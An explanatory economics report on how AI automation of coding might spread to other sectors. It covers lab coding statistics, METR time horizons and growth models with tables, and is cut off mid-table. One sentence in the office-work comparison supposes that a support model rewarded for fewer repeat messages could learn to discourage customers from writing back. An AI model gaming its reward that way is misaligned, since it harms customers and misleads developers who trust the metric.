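# Software-first automation: which sectors would follow coding, and how fast

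## What software-first automation means and how it could reach other sectors

Software-first automation is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over software production well before most other work, especially physical work. The leading AI companies have gone part of the way. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Claude's share was in the low single digits in February 2025, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Programmers elsewhere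 seem to rely on AI less. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

Most of what an economy produces is not code. Households spend their money largely on housing, health care, food and transport, and a model that writes flawless programs does not lay a pipe or set a broken wrist. Yet nearly every industry relies on software, and the models that write it can also read contracts and help design experiments. Given these facts, one person may expect automating software to modestly reduce one business cost, while another may expect it to start a much wider change. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by automating software.

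### Three meanings of automating software

Sometimes the claim is that software becomes cheap, perhaps close to free. Other sectors then gain as customers. A hospital pays less for its records system, a carmaker pays less for the code in its cars, and both may commission programs that weren't worth the money before. How much a sector gains depends on how much it already spent on software and what it can do with more of it.

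AI-written software can still be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At that rate, the median researcher would use about $550,000 worth over 230 working days, more than most programmers earn in a year. List prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and frontier research uses an unusually large amount of computing. Still, a firm that saves money on programmers may spend much of it on computing.

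Others use the term to mean that AI replaces software engineers. The effects would then reach other sectors through the labour market, as engineers look for different work and employers keep or pass on the wages they save. A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence that this is happening. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while Claude took over most of the coding. Few companies grow that fast, so Anthropic's headcount is a poor guide to what will happen to programmers in general. But its engineers evidently still had plenty to do, much of it directing and reviewing the model's work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported a company estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of research and development, far less than its share of the code. Agents at Anthropic also spend around 80 percent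 of their session time waiting for a human to answer or approve something, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Beginners have more reason to worry, since the junior share of the company's technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 percent.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives a parallel example from medicine. There are more radiologists today, and they are better paid, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton argued that hospitals should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, and automating some of their tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. He expects wages to fall where AI can do every task in a job, as it may for Uber drivers.

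The broadest claim is that the AI that codes can also do other work. If so, coding is only the first occupation that a general ability has reached, and cheap software is a by-product. An insurer would care less about the price of its claims system than about whether the model can settle claims. The obvious place to look for such transfer is remote work, meaning work that can be done entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Business Today reports some signs of it at Anthropic, where lawyers process more contracts and the accounts department processes more invoices than before. These are one company's figures about its own product, and the number of contracts doesn't measure their quality.

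Automation may not spread smoothly from coding to other sectors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* a recent speed-up in AI progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. In both fields a computer can check answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model tries many answers and developers reward the ones that succeed. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work without such checks.

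Any of these claims could come true without the others. Software could become cheap while the number of engineers rises, if customers order much more of it. Or AI could replace most engineers and still be of little use to a roofing firm.

### Where coding automation stands in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They then gave AI models the same tasks to estimate each model's horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled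 person an hour, regardless of how long the model itself runs.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than the roughly seven months METR (2026) found on the original data for 2019 to 2025. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the new estimate, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. If the 3.6-month pace held for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

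METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis dated 29 November 2026, reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts at which humans failed would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The available data were not enough to check whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

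A larger doubt is that real work in a company is messier than a test with a checkable answer. OpenAI's internal records give some idea of the difference. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents, working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23 to 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time was therefore probably a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's top figure. Automation is also uneven within programming. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that required code to run finished models for users.

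In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard of 80% success. He calculates that the horizon on real tasks is then about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher, and Naam argues that the gap is widening. Part of the gap exists because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may finish far sooner. That difference could account for as much as a factor of ten, which still leaves a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

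Judgment is the other weakness. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and staff found none of the evaluations good enough. The best model came close to the required standard, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly short. The week in the paper's title is a loose figure; METR's figure is 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.

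METR published a newer result on 30 November, but it measures how much AI helps a person and does not give a new horizon. In the pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned an older or a newer Claude model and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

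Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by mid-2026 the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The company's prospectus puts the daily amount of code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level by the end of that summer. These multiples almost certainly exceed the gain in useful output, because a model can produce long programs as readily as short ones. They do show that typing code is no longer the constraint at Anthropic.

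### How large the sectors are

Jones puts software at 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. In official statistics for 2024, manufacturing made up about 10 percent of GDP and construction about 4.5 percent, so the combined output of these two physical sectors is about seven times that of software.

The contrast in jobs is sharper. Manufacturers employed almost 13 million people in 2024, roughly 8 percent of US payroll jobs, and construction firms employed a little over 8 million, roughly 5 percent. There were about 1.7 million software developers, close to 1 percent, and many of them worked for banks, retailers and manufacturers rather than software companies. These shares change slowly, so the 2024 figures are still a fair guide.

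### Cost shares, weak links and growth

A bakery can illustrate the economics of why size matters. Of every $100 the bakery spends, $45 goes to wages, $35 to flour and other ingredients, $18 to ovens, rent and power, and $2 to software that scales the recipes and plans the day's batches. An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it, so software's cost share here is 2 percent. If the software becomes free and the bakery changes nothing else, the same bread costs $98 to make.

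The bakery can save more if extra software can replace some of the other inputs it pays for. For example, better planning might reduce flour waste or save the bakers an hour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other inputs, the bakery uses about σ percent more of it relative to them.

Suppose the price of software halves. If σ is 0.5, the bakery uses about 1.4 times as much software relative to everything else. That is too little to offset the lower price, so software's share of costs falls from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent. If σ is 2, the bakery uses four times as much, and the share rises to about 3.9 percent. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, which work together, and an input takes up less of the budget as it gets cheaper. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and the one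 that gets cheaper takes up a growing share of the budget.

Complements give rise to weak links. A weak link is an essential task that limits total output, however cheap the other tasks become. If the bakery's oven holds 200 loaves a day, the bakery can't make more than 200, even with perfect recipe software. Ovens become scarce, so whoever rents them out can charge more. Jones imagines a chain of 20 links in which 17 become infinitely strong. The chain is hardly better, because the other three can still break. Jones's real-world example is computing. Each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

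Economists also distinguish a level effect, a one-time rise in output, from a growth effect, a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. If free software lets the bakery make 204 loaves for the money that used to make 200, and it still makes 204 the next year, that is a level effect. It is a growth effect if the software instead finds a new improvement every year, each worth 1 percent more bread from the same bakers and ovens. Economists would record this as rising total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The yearly improvements match the one-time gain after two years, and after thirty the bakery makes about 35 percent more bread than at the start.

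A level effect is easy to confuse with a lasting rise in the growth rate while the change is under way. A one-time gain of 10 percent spread over a decade adds nearly a percentage point to annual growth until the decade ends. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, so a level effect of 2 percent equals about one ordinary year of growth.

### The routes from software to other sectors

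A spillover occurs when automating one sector changes the costs, output or technology of another. Automating software could have several spillovers. Firms in every industry buy software, so cheaper software would cut their costs. The skills a model learns for coding may carry over to other computer work. AI could speed up research, including research into better chips. It could also control robots well enough for them to handle varied physical tasks, and those robots could help build more machines. Each of these effects depends on firms adopting the technology.

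## What free software, and then free office work, would add to output

Economists usually use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to estimate how a productivity gain in one sector affects the whole economy. Under the theorem, a small rise in a sector's productivity raises total output by that rise times the sector's sales as a share of GDP. If a sector with sales equal to 3 percent of GDP produces 10 percent more from the same inputs, the economy gains about 0.3 percent. The calculation uses sales rather than the sector's own contribution to GDP because the improvement also saves materials and services that the sector buys from others.

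The theorem doesn't require an estimate of σ, because a firm that already uses the best mix of inputs gains almost nothing from changing it slightly. When a price falls a little, nearly the whole gain is therefore the saving on what the firm already buys. The theorem assumes competitive markets, and it fails when the price falls a lot.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks instead of sectors, multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He estimated that AI could profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, MIT Sloan reports. If AI made those tasks a fifth cheaper, output would rise by 1 percent. Acemoglu himself estimates that GDP would rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

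The multiplication is hard to fault, but its inputs are open to dispute. Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Over ten years, these rates would raise TFP by less than 1 percent and about 7 percent, respectively.

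### Infinitely productive software

Free software would be too large a change for Hulten's theorem to measure its value. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which machines perform some group of tasks with unlimited productivity while the rest of the economy stays the same.

Call the output of those tasks X and the output of all other tasks Z. Total output Y depends on both, through a standard formula in which σ is constant:

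Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·Z^((σ−1)/σ)

The weights a and b are fixed. In a competitive economy, each term's fraction of the right-hand side equals the cost share of its tasks. If software's cost share is s, the X term is a fraction s of the right-hand side and the Z term is 1−s.

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5 it is −1, so the X term is just a divided by X. As X grows without limit, this term shrinks to zero, and the right-hand side falls to 1−s times its old value. Removing the exponent turns that fall into a rise in output:

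new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent in this result is 1. Software's share of GDP is about 2 percent, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to cognitive labour, meaning remote work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one third.

| σ | Free software, nothing else changes | Free software, freed resources move | Free cognitive labour, nothing else changes | Free cognitive labour, freed resources move |
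|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8% | 238% | 406% |

The columns headed "nothing else changes" use Jones and Tonetti's formula, which holds Z fixed, so the programmers and office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. This is why the first row shows a gain of only 0.7 percent, even though the bakery in the previous section saved $2 in every $100 when software became free and could buy 2 percent more flour, ovens and bakers. If everyone and everything that AI freed were equally useful in the remaining tasks, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s), which the other two columns include.

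The difference between the two columns is about two percentage points for software but very large for cognitive labour, where the jobs displaced workers move into can matter as much as σ. Few accountants could become electricians within a month, so the output gain partway through such a change would probably fall between the two columns.

The results also rise steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.9, free software would raise output by 20 percent even if no one changed jobs, and free cognitive labour would multiply it by 38. At σ = 1, the formula gives infinite output because no task is essential.

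Jones and Tonetti choose σ = 0.3, which gives gains of 0.9 percent for software and 19 percent for cognitive labour (the paper has 18). Their first reason is that most studies of how easily firms swap labour for capital find an elasticity below 1. One review they cite puts the average at 0.3, and recent papers put the elasticity between 0.4 and 0.7. Their second reason is that these estimates should overstate σ, because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks, whereas σ applies to a fixed division of tasks between people and machines.

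Their other evidence is the share of business income that goes to computing equipment, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The fall is consistent with computing being a complement to other inputs, because a complement's share of income shrinks as it becomes more abundant. This evidence is suggestive at best for software, since the figures cover equipment, and the 1990s show that the share can rise for years when firms find new uses for an input.

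### What the 2 percent leaves out

The 2 percent figure comes from the output of the publishing industry, which includes companies that sell software. It leaves out the programs that banks, hospitals and carmakers write for themselves. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader measure, which includes software that firms write in-house and the research that goes into it. That measure comes to about 6 percent of the US business economy outside farming.

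With a cost share of 6 percent, free software raises output by 2.7 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 6.4 percent at σ = 0.5, again assuming nothing else changes. This broader share seems better for this question because an AI that writes programs for free would save a bank the wages of its own programmers, just as it would save the bank's suppliers the wages of theirs.

Software is also an investment good. Firms use a program for years, so national accounts treat it as capital, like machinery. When a capital good becomes cheaper, firms gradually accumulate more of it, which raises output and allows more investment of every kind. Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves out the effect of this added investment. In a textbook growth model where capital earns 35 percent of income, the US average since 1950, a 2 percent gain in productivity raises output by about 3 percent once investment has caught up.

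Vom Lehn and Winberry (2019), in *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle*, give another reason to treat investment goods separately. They find that a few "investment hubs" produce most of the capital goods that other industries buy. In their model, a shock to the hubs or their main suppliers has a large effect on employment in the whole economy. This supports the idea that producers of capital goods matter more than their size suggests, but the study is about booms and recessions and does not estimate the effect of cheap software on output.

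Recent productivity growth is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a small gain. US output per hour grew by an average of 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, and Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software contributed half of that growth. Their estimate combines productivity gains among software makers, which add to growth in proportion to those makers' size, with the effect of giving workers in other industries more software to use. If they exclude the software that other industries write for themselves, the share falls to 30 percent.

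Half of 2 percent is one percentage point a year, or about 7 percent over the seven years. That is more than infinite software could add under Jones and Tonetti's formula at σ = 0.5, even with the broad cost share. Either firms kept finding new work for software, which kept its share of costs higher than a low σ predicts, or growth accounting credits software with improvements that had other causes. Both are plausible. Growth accounting divides up growth according to what firms pay for each input, and it can't show what would have happened without one of them.

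These figures are better evidence about the value of software than about the value of AI, because people wrote nearly all of the software in those years. Bontadini and colleagues read them as an early sign of AI, partly because researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but that is a stretch. They estimate that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the US, and about 0.3 points in Europe.

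The formula also misses new uses of software, because it starts from what firms spend on software today. If a roofing company has never ordered a custom program, the formula includes no gain for it when such programs become free. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, in which an invention is a new way of doing an old task, as a tractor is a new way to till soil. They report that a version in which new goods create new tasks was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

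It is unclear from history how much new uses would add. Epoch AI contrasts farming, which shrank to 1 or 2 percent of US GDP as machines took over the work, with textiles in industrial Britain, where mechanisation made the industry a larger part of the economy. People can eat only so much, but they bought far more cloth when it became cheap. So far, demand for software has grown more like demand for cloth than demand for food.

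Leaving new uses aside, free software would add roughly 1 to 6 percent to output for values of σ between 0.3 and 0.5. With σ at 0.75 and the broad cost share, the gain would be about 20 percent. The lower range is a one-time increase in the level of output, equal to between six months and three years of ordinary growth. To transform the economy, automated coding would have to do more than make software free.

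### Simulating a longer run of automation

AI would keep taking over tasks after mastering software. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a model in which the economy spends part of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Weak links still limit output, with σ set at 0.3.

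In one version, machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. Growth speeds up slowly. Their projections have changed between drafts, as the table shows. The most recent figures are in slides Jones presented in May 2026.

| Version | Output above trend, 2040 | Output above trend, 2060 |
|---|---|---|
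| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% |
| May 2026 slides | 4% | 15% |

The estimated advantage of machines, at least 3.6 points a year, is a shakier part of the exercise. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks firms had automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it. In January, they called this the weak link of their results. In the March draft, halving ChatGPT's automation rate cuts the estimated advantage to at least 0.1 points a year. So the simulation is useful for showing how weak links slow an acceleration, but much less useful for forecasting a particular year.

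The other version assumes machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage is 9.5 points. In the May slides, growth reaches about 7 percent a year by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. According to the March draft, income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. This version starts with 4.7 percent growth in 2020, more than twice the actual trend, so the economy has already fallen behind it.

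Two critics argue that even the fast version is too cautious, or that the model is the wrong one for AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that research in the model improves all tasks at once, whereas in reality a task that delays everything else becomes expensive, which attracts inventors. This is a valid objection to the simulation. If electricians became the scarcest workers, companies would spend heavily on machines that do electrical work, and that weak link would probably be automated sooner than in a model without such incentives. The objection doesn't change the result for free software, because that calculation takes the remaining weak links as given.

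Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a kind of labour that firms can multiply by investing in it. This helps less than it seems to, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough at, and digital workers are such machines. They can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient, however many copies a firm runs.

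A better point is that AI may help people with the tasks it can't take over. An electrician with a good diagnostic assistant finishes more jobs in a day, which strengthens a weak link without automating it. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so they largely leave out such gains. Coey also suggests that AI may change how research itself works, but acknowledges that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

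Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, with σ at 0.2. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the paper's fastest scenario. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030.

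The claim about σ is half right. With a low σ, a shortage of energy or land would still hold back output, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a limit. But a shortage of workers stops limiting output once machines can do every essential task, because factories can build more machines but not more people. Output can then grow as fast as the machines multiply and improve. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same property, so the two sides disagree mainly about when capable robots will arrive. Bayesian Investor's evidence for 2030 is largely METR's time-horizon trend, which the blog extends to physical tasks. But METR measures work on a computer, and robots can fail for reasons that don't arise in that work.

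### Automating all remote work

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, tried to estimate what would happen if AI took over all remote work but robotics did not improve. He had the language model GPT-4o classify the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and found that 34 percent of them could be done remotely. Whole jobs are harder to automate this way, because the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations.

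Barnett then used the same kind of production formula as Jones and Tonetti, with remote and in-person work as the two inputs. He increased the amount of remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000, as if data centres housed tens of billions of digital workers. With σ at 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, output roughly doubles. With σ at 10, it rises well over tenfold. His formula gives about 30 times as much output with 100 times as much remote work, and about 300 times as much with 1,000 times as much remote work. Barnett thinks a tenfold expansion is probable.

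At σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 50 percent for a cost share of 34 percent. The two estimates differ because Barnett assumes that half of the people AI displaces find in-person jobs. The in-person workforce then grows from 66 percent of all workers to 83 percent, a factor of 1.26. Multiplying this by the formula's factor of 1.52 gives 1.91, which Barnett rounds to a doubling. If all the displaced workers found in-person jobs, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level.

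The two cost shares are similar, but they also differ in that Jones and Tonetti's one third is a share of GDP and Barnett's 34 percent is a share of work. If labour receives two thirds of GDP and remote tasks pay the same as other tasks, 34 percent of work is about 23 percent of GDP. At σ = 0.5, the formula then gives a gain of 29 percent before anyone changes jobs. The gain is likely to be higher, because remote tasks probably pay better than average. An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that the 37 percent of US jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46 percent of wages.

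Whether output doubles or rises tenfold depends mostly on σ, and Barnett's main evidence for a high value is the pandemic. In 2020 about a third of American workers suddenly began working from home. Barnett argues that output should have collapsed if in-person and remote work were strong complements. GDP fell by about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected, and much of the fall could have come from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett also fitted his formula to US data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, but he warns readers not to take that number seriously.

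During the pandemic, office workers such as accountants kept up their output at home because their work had never depended much on where they did it. This doesn't show that remote work can replace in-person work, as Barnett needs it to. Evidence for that would be, for example, a hospital that coped with a shortage of nurses by hiring more accountants. The workers who went home were also those whose jobs suited it best, and government spending supported the economy at the same time. Both facts push the estimate of σ upward.

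Barnett concedes that the data may instead mean far more work is remote than his classification found. He argues that the conclusion would be the same, since AI could then take over more of the economy. A larger remote share does imply a large but limited gain. If half of all work were remote and σ were 0.5, automating that half would double output before anyone changed jobs. A tenfold rise would also require a high σ.

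His second piece of evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily college-educated workers replace less-educated ones. Most lie between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggests a value nearer to 4. But education is a loose proxy for remote work, since surgeons and dentists are among the most educated workers and work with their hands.

Even an accurate estimate of today's σ may be a poor guide to the effects of a hundredfold increase in remote work. A published reply to Barnett illustrates this with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers. Both firms use remote and in-person work, but neither can easily replace one with the other. Customers readily switch from bricklaying to accounting when accounting gets cheaper, so the economy as a whole appears very flexible. As remote work becomes nearly free, in-person work makes up almost all of both firms'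 costs. Switching to accounting then helps little, because the accounting firm is also short of in-person workers.

In one case, σ for this economy starts at about 10, but output levels off at 2.3 times its original value. This example is artificial, since its customers are almost indifferent between accounts and walls. In another case, output still rises fiftyfold. The first case proves that a tight bottleneck can emerge later even if σ is high today, but not that one is likely.

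*AI and Scale* (2026) finds a similar pattern from a less contrived starting point. Its model of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, includes the fixed cost of training a system for each task, which large firms can spread over more work. The model projects that by 2035 this automation will reach 23 percent of firms, which employ 60 percent of workers. As it spreads, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1.

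A σ above 1 is believable for the first stretch of automation, because firms begin with the work that is easiest to hand over, but a value below 1 is the better assumption for a change as large as the one Barnett imagines. That makes his pessimistic case more credible than the one he prefers, though it may still be too optimistic. He took the value of 0.5 from studies of how people choose between food and other goods, which have little to do with how a firm organises work. Still, a gain of 30 to 100 percent would be larger than free software alone could plausibly deliver.

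### Three scenarios to 2030

All of these calculations let AI's abilities become unlimited, and most ignore how long firms take to use it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) limits AI's abilities and accounts for the time firms need to adopt it. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September. It covers a shorter period, to the start of 2030, and leaves out advances in robotics, which makes it unusually close to software-first automation.

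The method begins with Hulten's theorem. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, workers and firms use it for 40 percent of that work, and the cost of each task they use it for falls by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of income. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45 gives a productivity gain of 3.2 percent. The exact solution, which allows for weak links with σ at 0.5, is 2.9 percent, so Hulten's theorem is still accurate for a change of this size.

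| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
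| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of work, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 this figure roughly triples to 4 percent in the modest scenario and reaches 30 percent in the extreme one, about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Acemoglu's 5 percent within a decade is close to the modest scenario, and the substantial scenario passes 5 percent well before 2030.

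Capital explains much of the difference between productivity and output. In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by only 13 percent but output rises by 32 percent, because AI makes investment so profitable that the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been. Output rises by only 21 percent if investors respond sluggishly, and by 43 percent if they supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. If an economy automates its office work in a few years, how fast companies can build data centres and power plants may therefore matter as much as what the models can do.

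The scenarios also show how much depends on people changing jobs. In normal times, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find work take a job outside the cognitive occupations. Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced workers would switch to in-person work therefore looks optimistic for the first few years. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18 percent.

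Meanwhile, the electricians, cooks and carers whose work AI can't do earn a third more than they would have without AI. Their wages rise because their work now limits how much the economy can produce. As their wages rise, so does the value of a robot that can do their work.

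## Which other computer-based work follows coding

AI will probably reach some office jobs years before others, although the estimates above mostly treat office work as a block that AI takes over at once or at a steady pace. The reasons AI reached coding first give some idea of which jobs it will reach sooner.

### Why coding came first

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) compares coding agents with robots and names four conditions that helped coding agents succeed. Automated tests show within seconds whether a program works, which suits reinforcement learning. Decades of public code supply training examples. The work is already digital, so an agent reads files and error messages directly, whereas a robot has to infer the state of a room from its cameras. Practice also takes few resources, because developers can copy a software project thousands of times, let models break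 the copies, and start again.

Mistakes are also easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they may lose only a few minutes if an agent ruins a file.

AI developers also had a commercial reason to automate coding first. They employ many programmers and were the first users of their own coding models. Their staff notice a model's failures the same day, whereas a company that sells AI to insurers has to wait for the insurers to report them. Each improvement in the coding models also speeds up the developer's own research.

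Which computer-based work follows coding probably depends most on whether results can be checked automatically. AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way, and less in law, which also has a vast public record, or in writing emails, which is just as digital.

### How five other kinds of work compare

The table applies these criteria to five kinds of office work. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

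| Work | Automatic check | Training examples | Already digital | Undoing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Partial: books must balance and match bank records | Mostly private | Almost entirely | Easy until the accounts are filed |
| Customer support | Partial: whether the customer writes again | Large private archives | Yes, for chat and email | Usually cheap |
| Legal drafting | Weak: software can check citations, but not whether a clause will hold up | Many public rulings and contracts | Mostly | Easy until someone signs |
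| Engineering design | Good where simulations are accurate | Mostly private | Mostly, but in graphical programs | Easy until someone builds it |
| Management | Weak: results are slow and have many causes | Few records link decisions to results | Partly | Often hard |

Accounting looks closest to coding, but its checks miss many errors. If an accountant records a repair as new equipment, the company's profit is overstated but the books still balance. Customer support has a similar problem, since a customer who never writes again may be satisfied or may have given up. If developers reward a model for preventing repeat messages, it could learn to discourage customers from writing back.

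Management does worst on nearly every criterion, and AI agents have done badly in early tests of it. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business against competitors and try to maximise its cash. Every model finished with less cash than it started with, even when the researchers made planning easier by shortening the simulation from 500 days to 50. Models have improved since that test in June. But managers also rely on knowing their company, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with new hires or outside contractors, who lack that knowledge.

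### Two ways for skill to carry over

AI could spread from coding to other office work through general ability: a new model that writes better code may also write better contracts.

Coding agents could also automate other jobs by writing software to do them. Suppose an accountant has to match 10,000 invoices with payments. A coding agent can write a program that matches them and lists the exceptions, so the model doesn't have to read most of the invoices. Accounting then gains some of coding's advantages, because the accountant can test the program and run it again. This approach helps much less with tasks such as calming an angry customer.

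Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same tasks with and without the ability to write and run code. If its accounting got much worse without code while its contracts stayed the same, tools would explain the success in accounting but not in law. Developers could also train a model further on code alone and see whether its contracts improve. If they did, that would rule out a third explanation, that developers have been training their models on contracts too and no skill has carried over.

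The best evidence for general improvement comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 language models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

| Type of work | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
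| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

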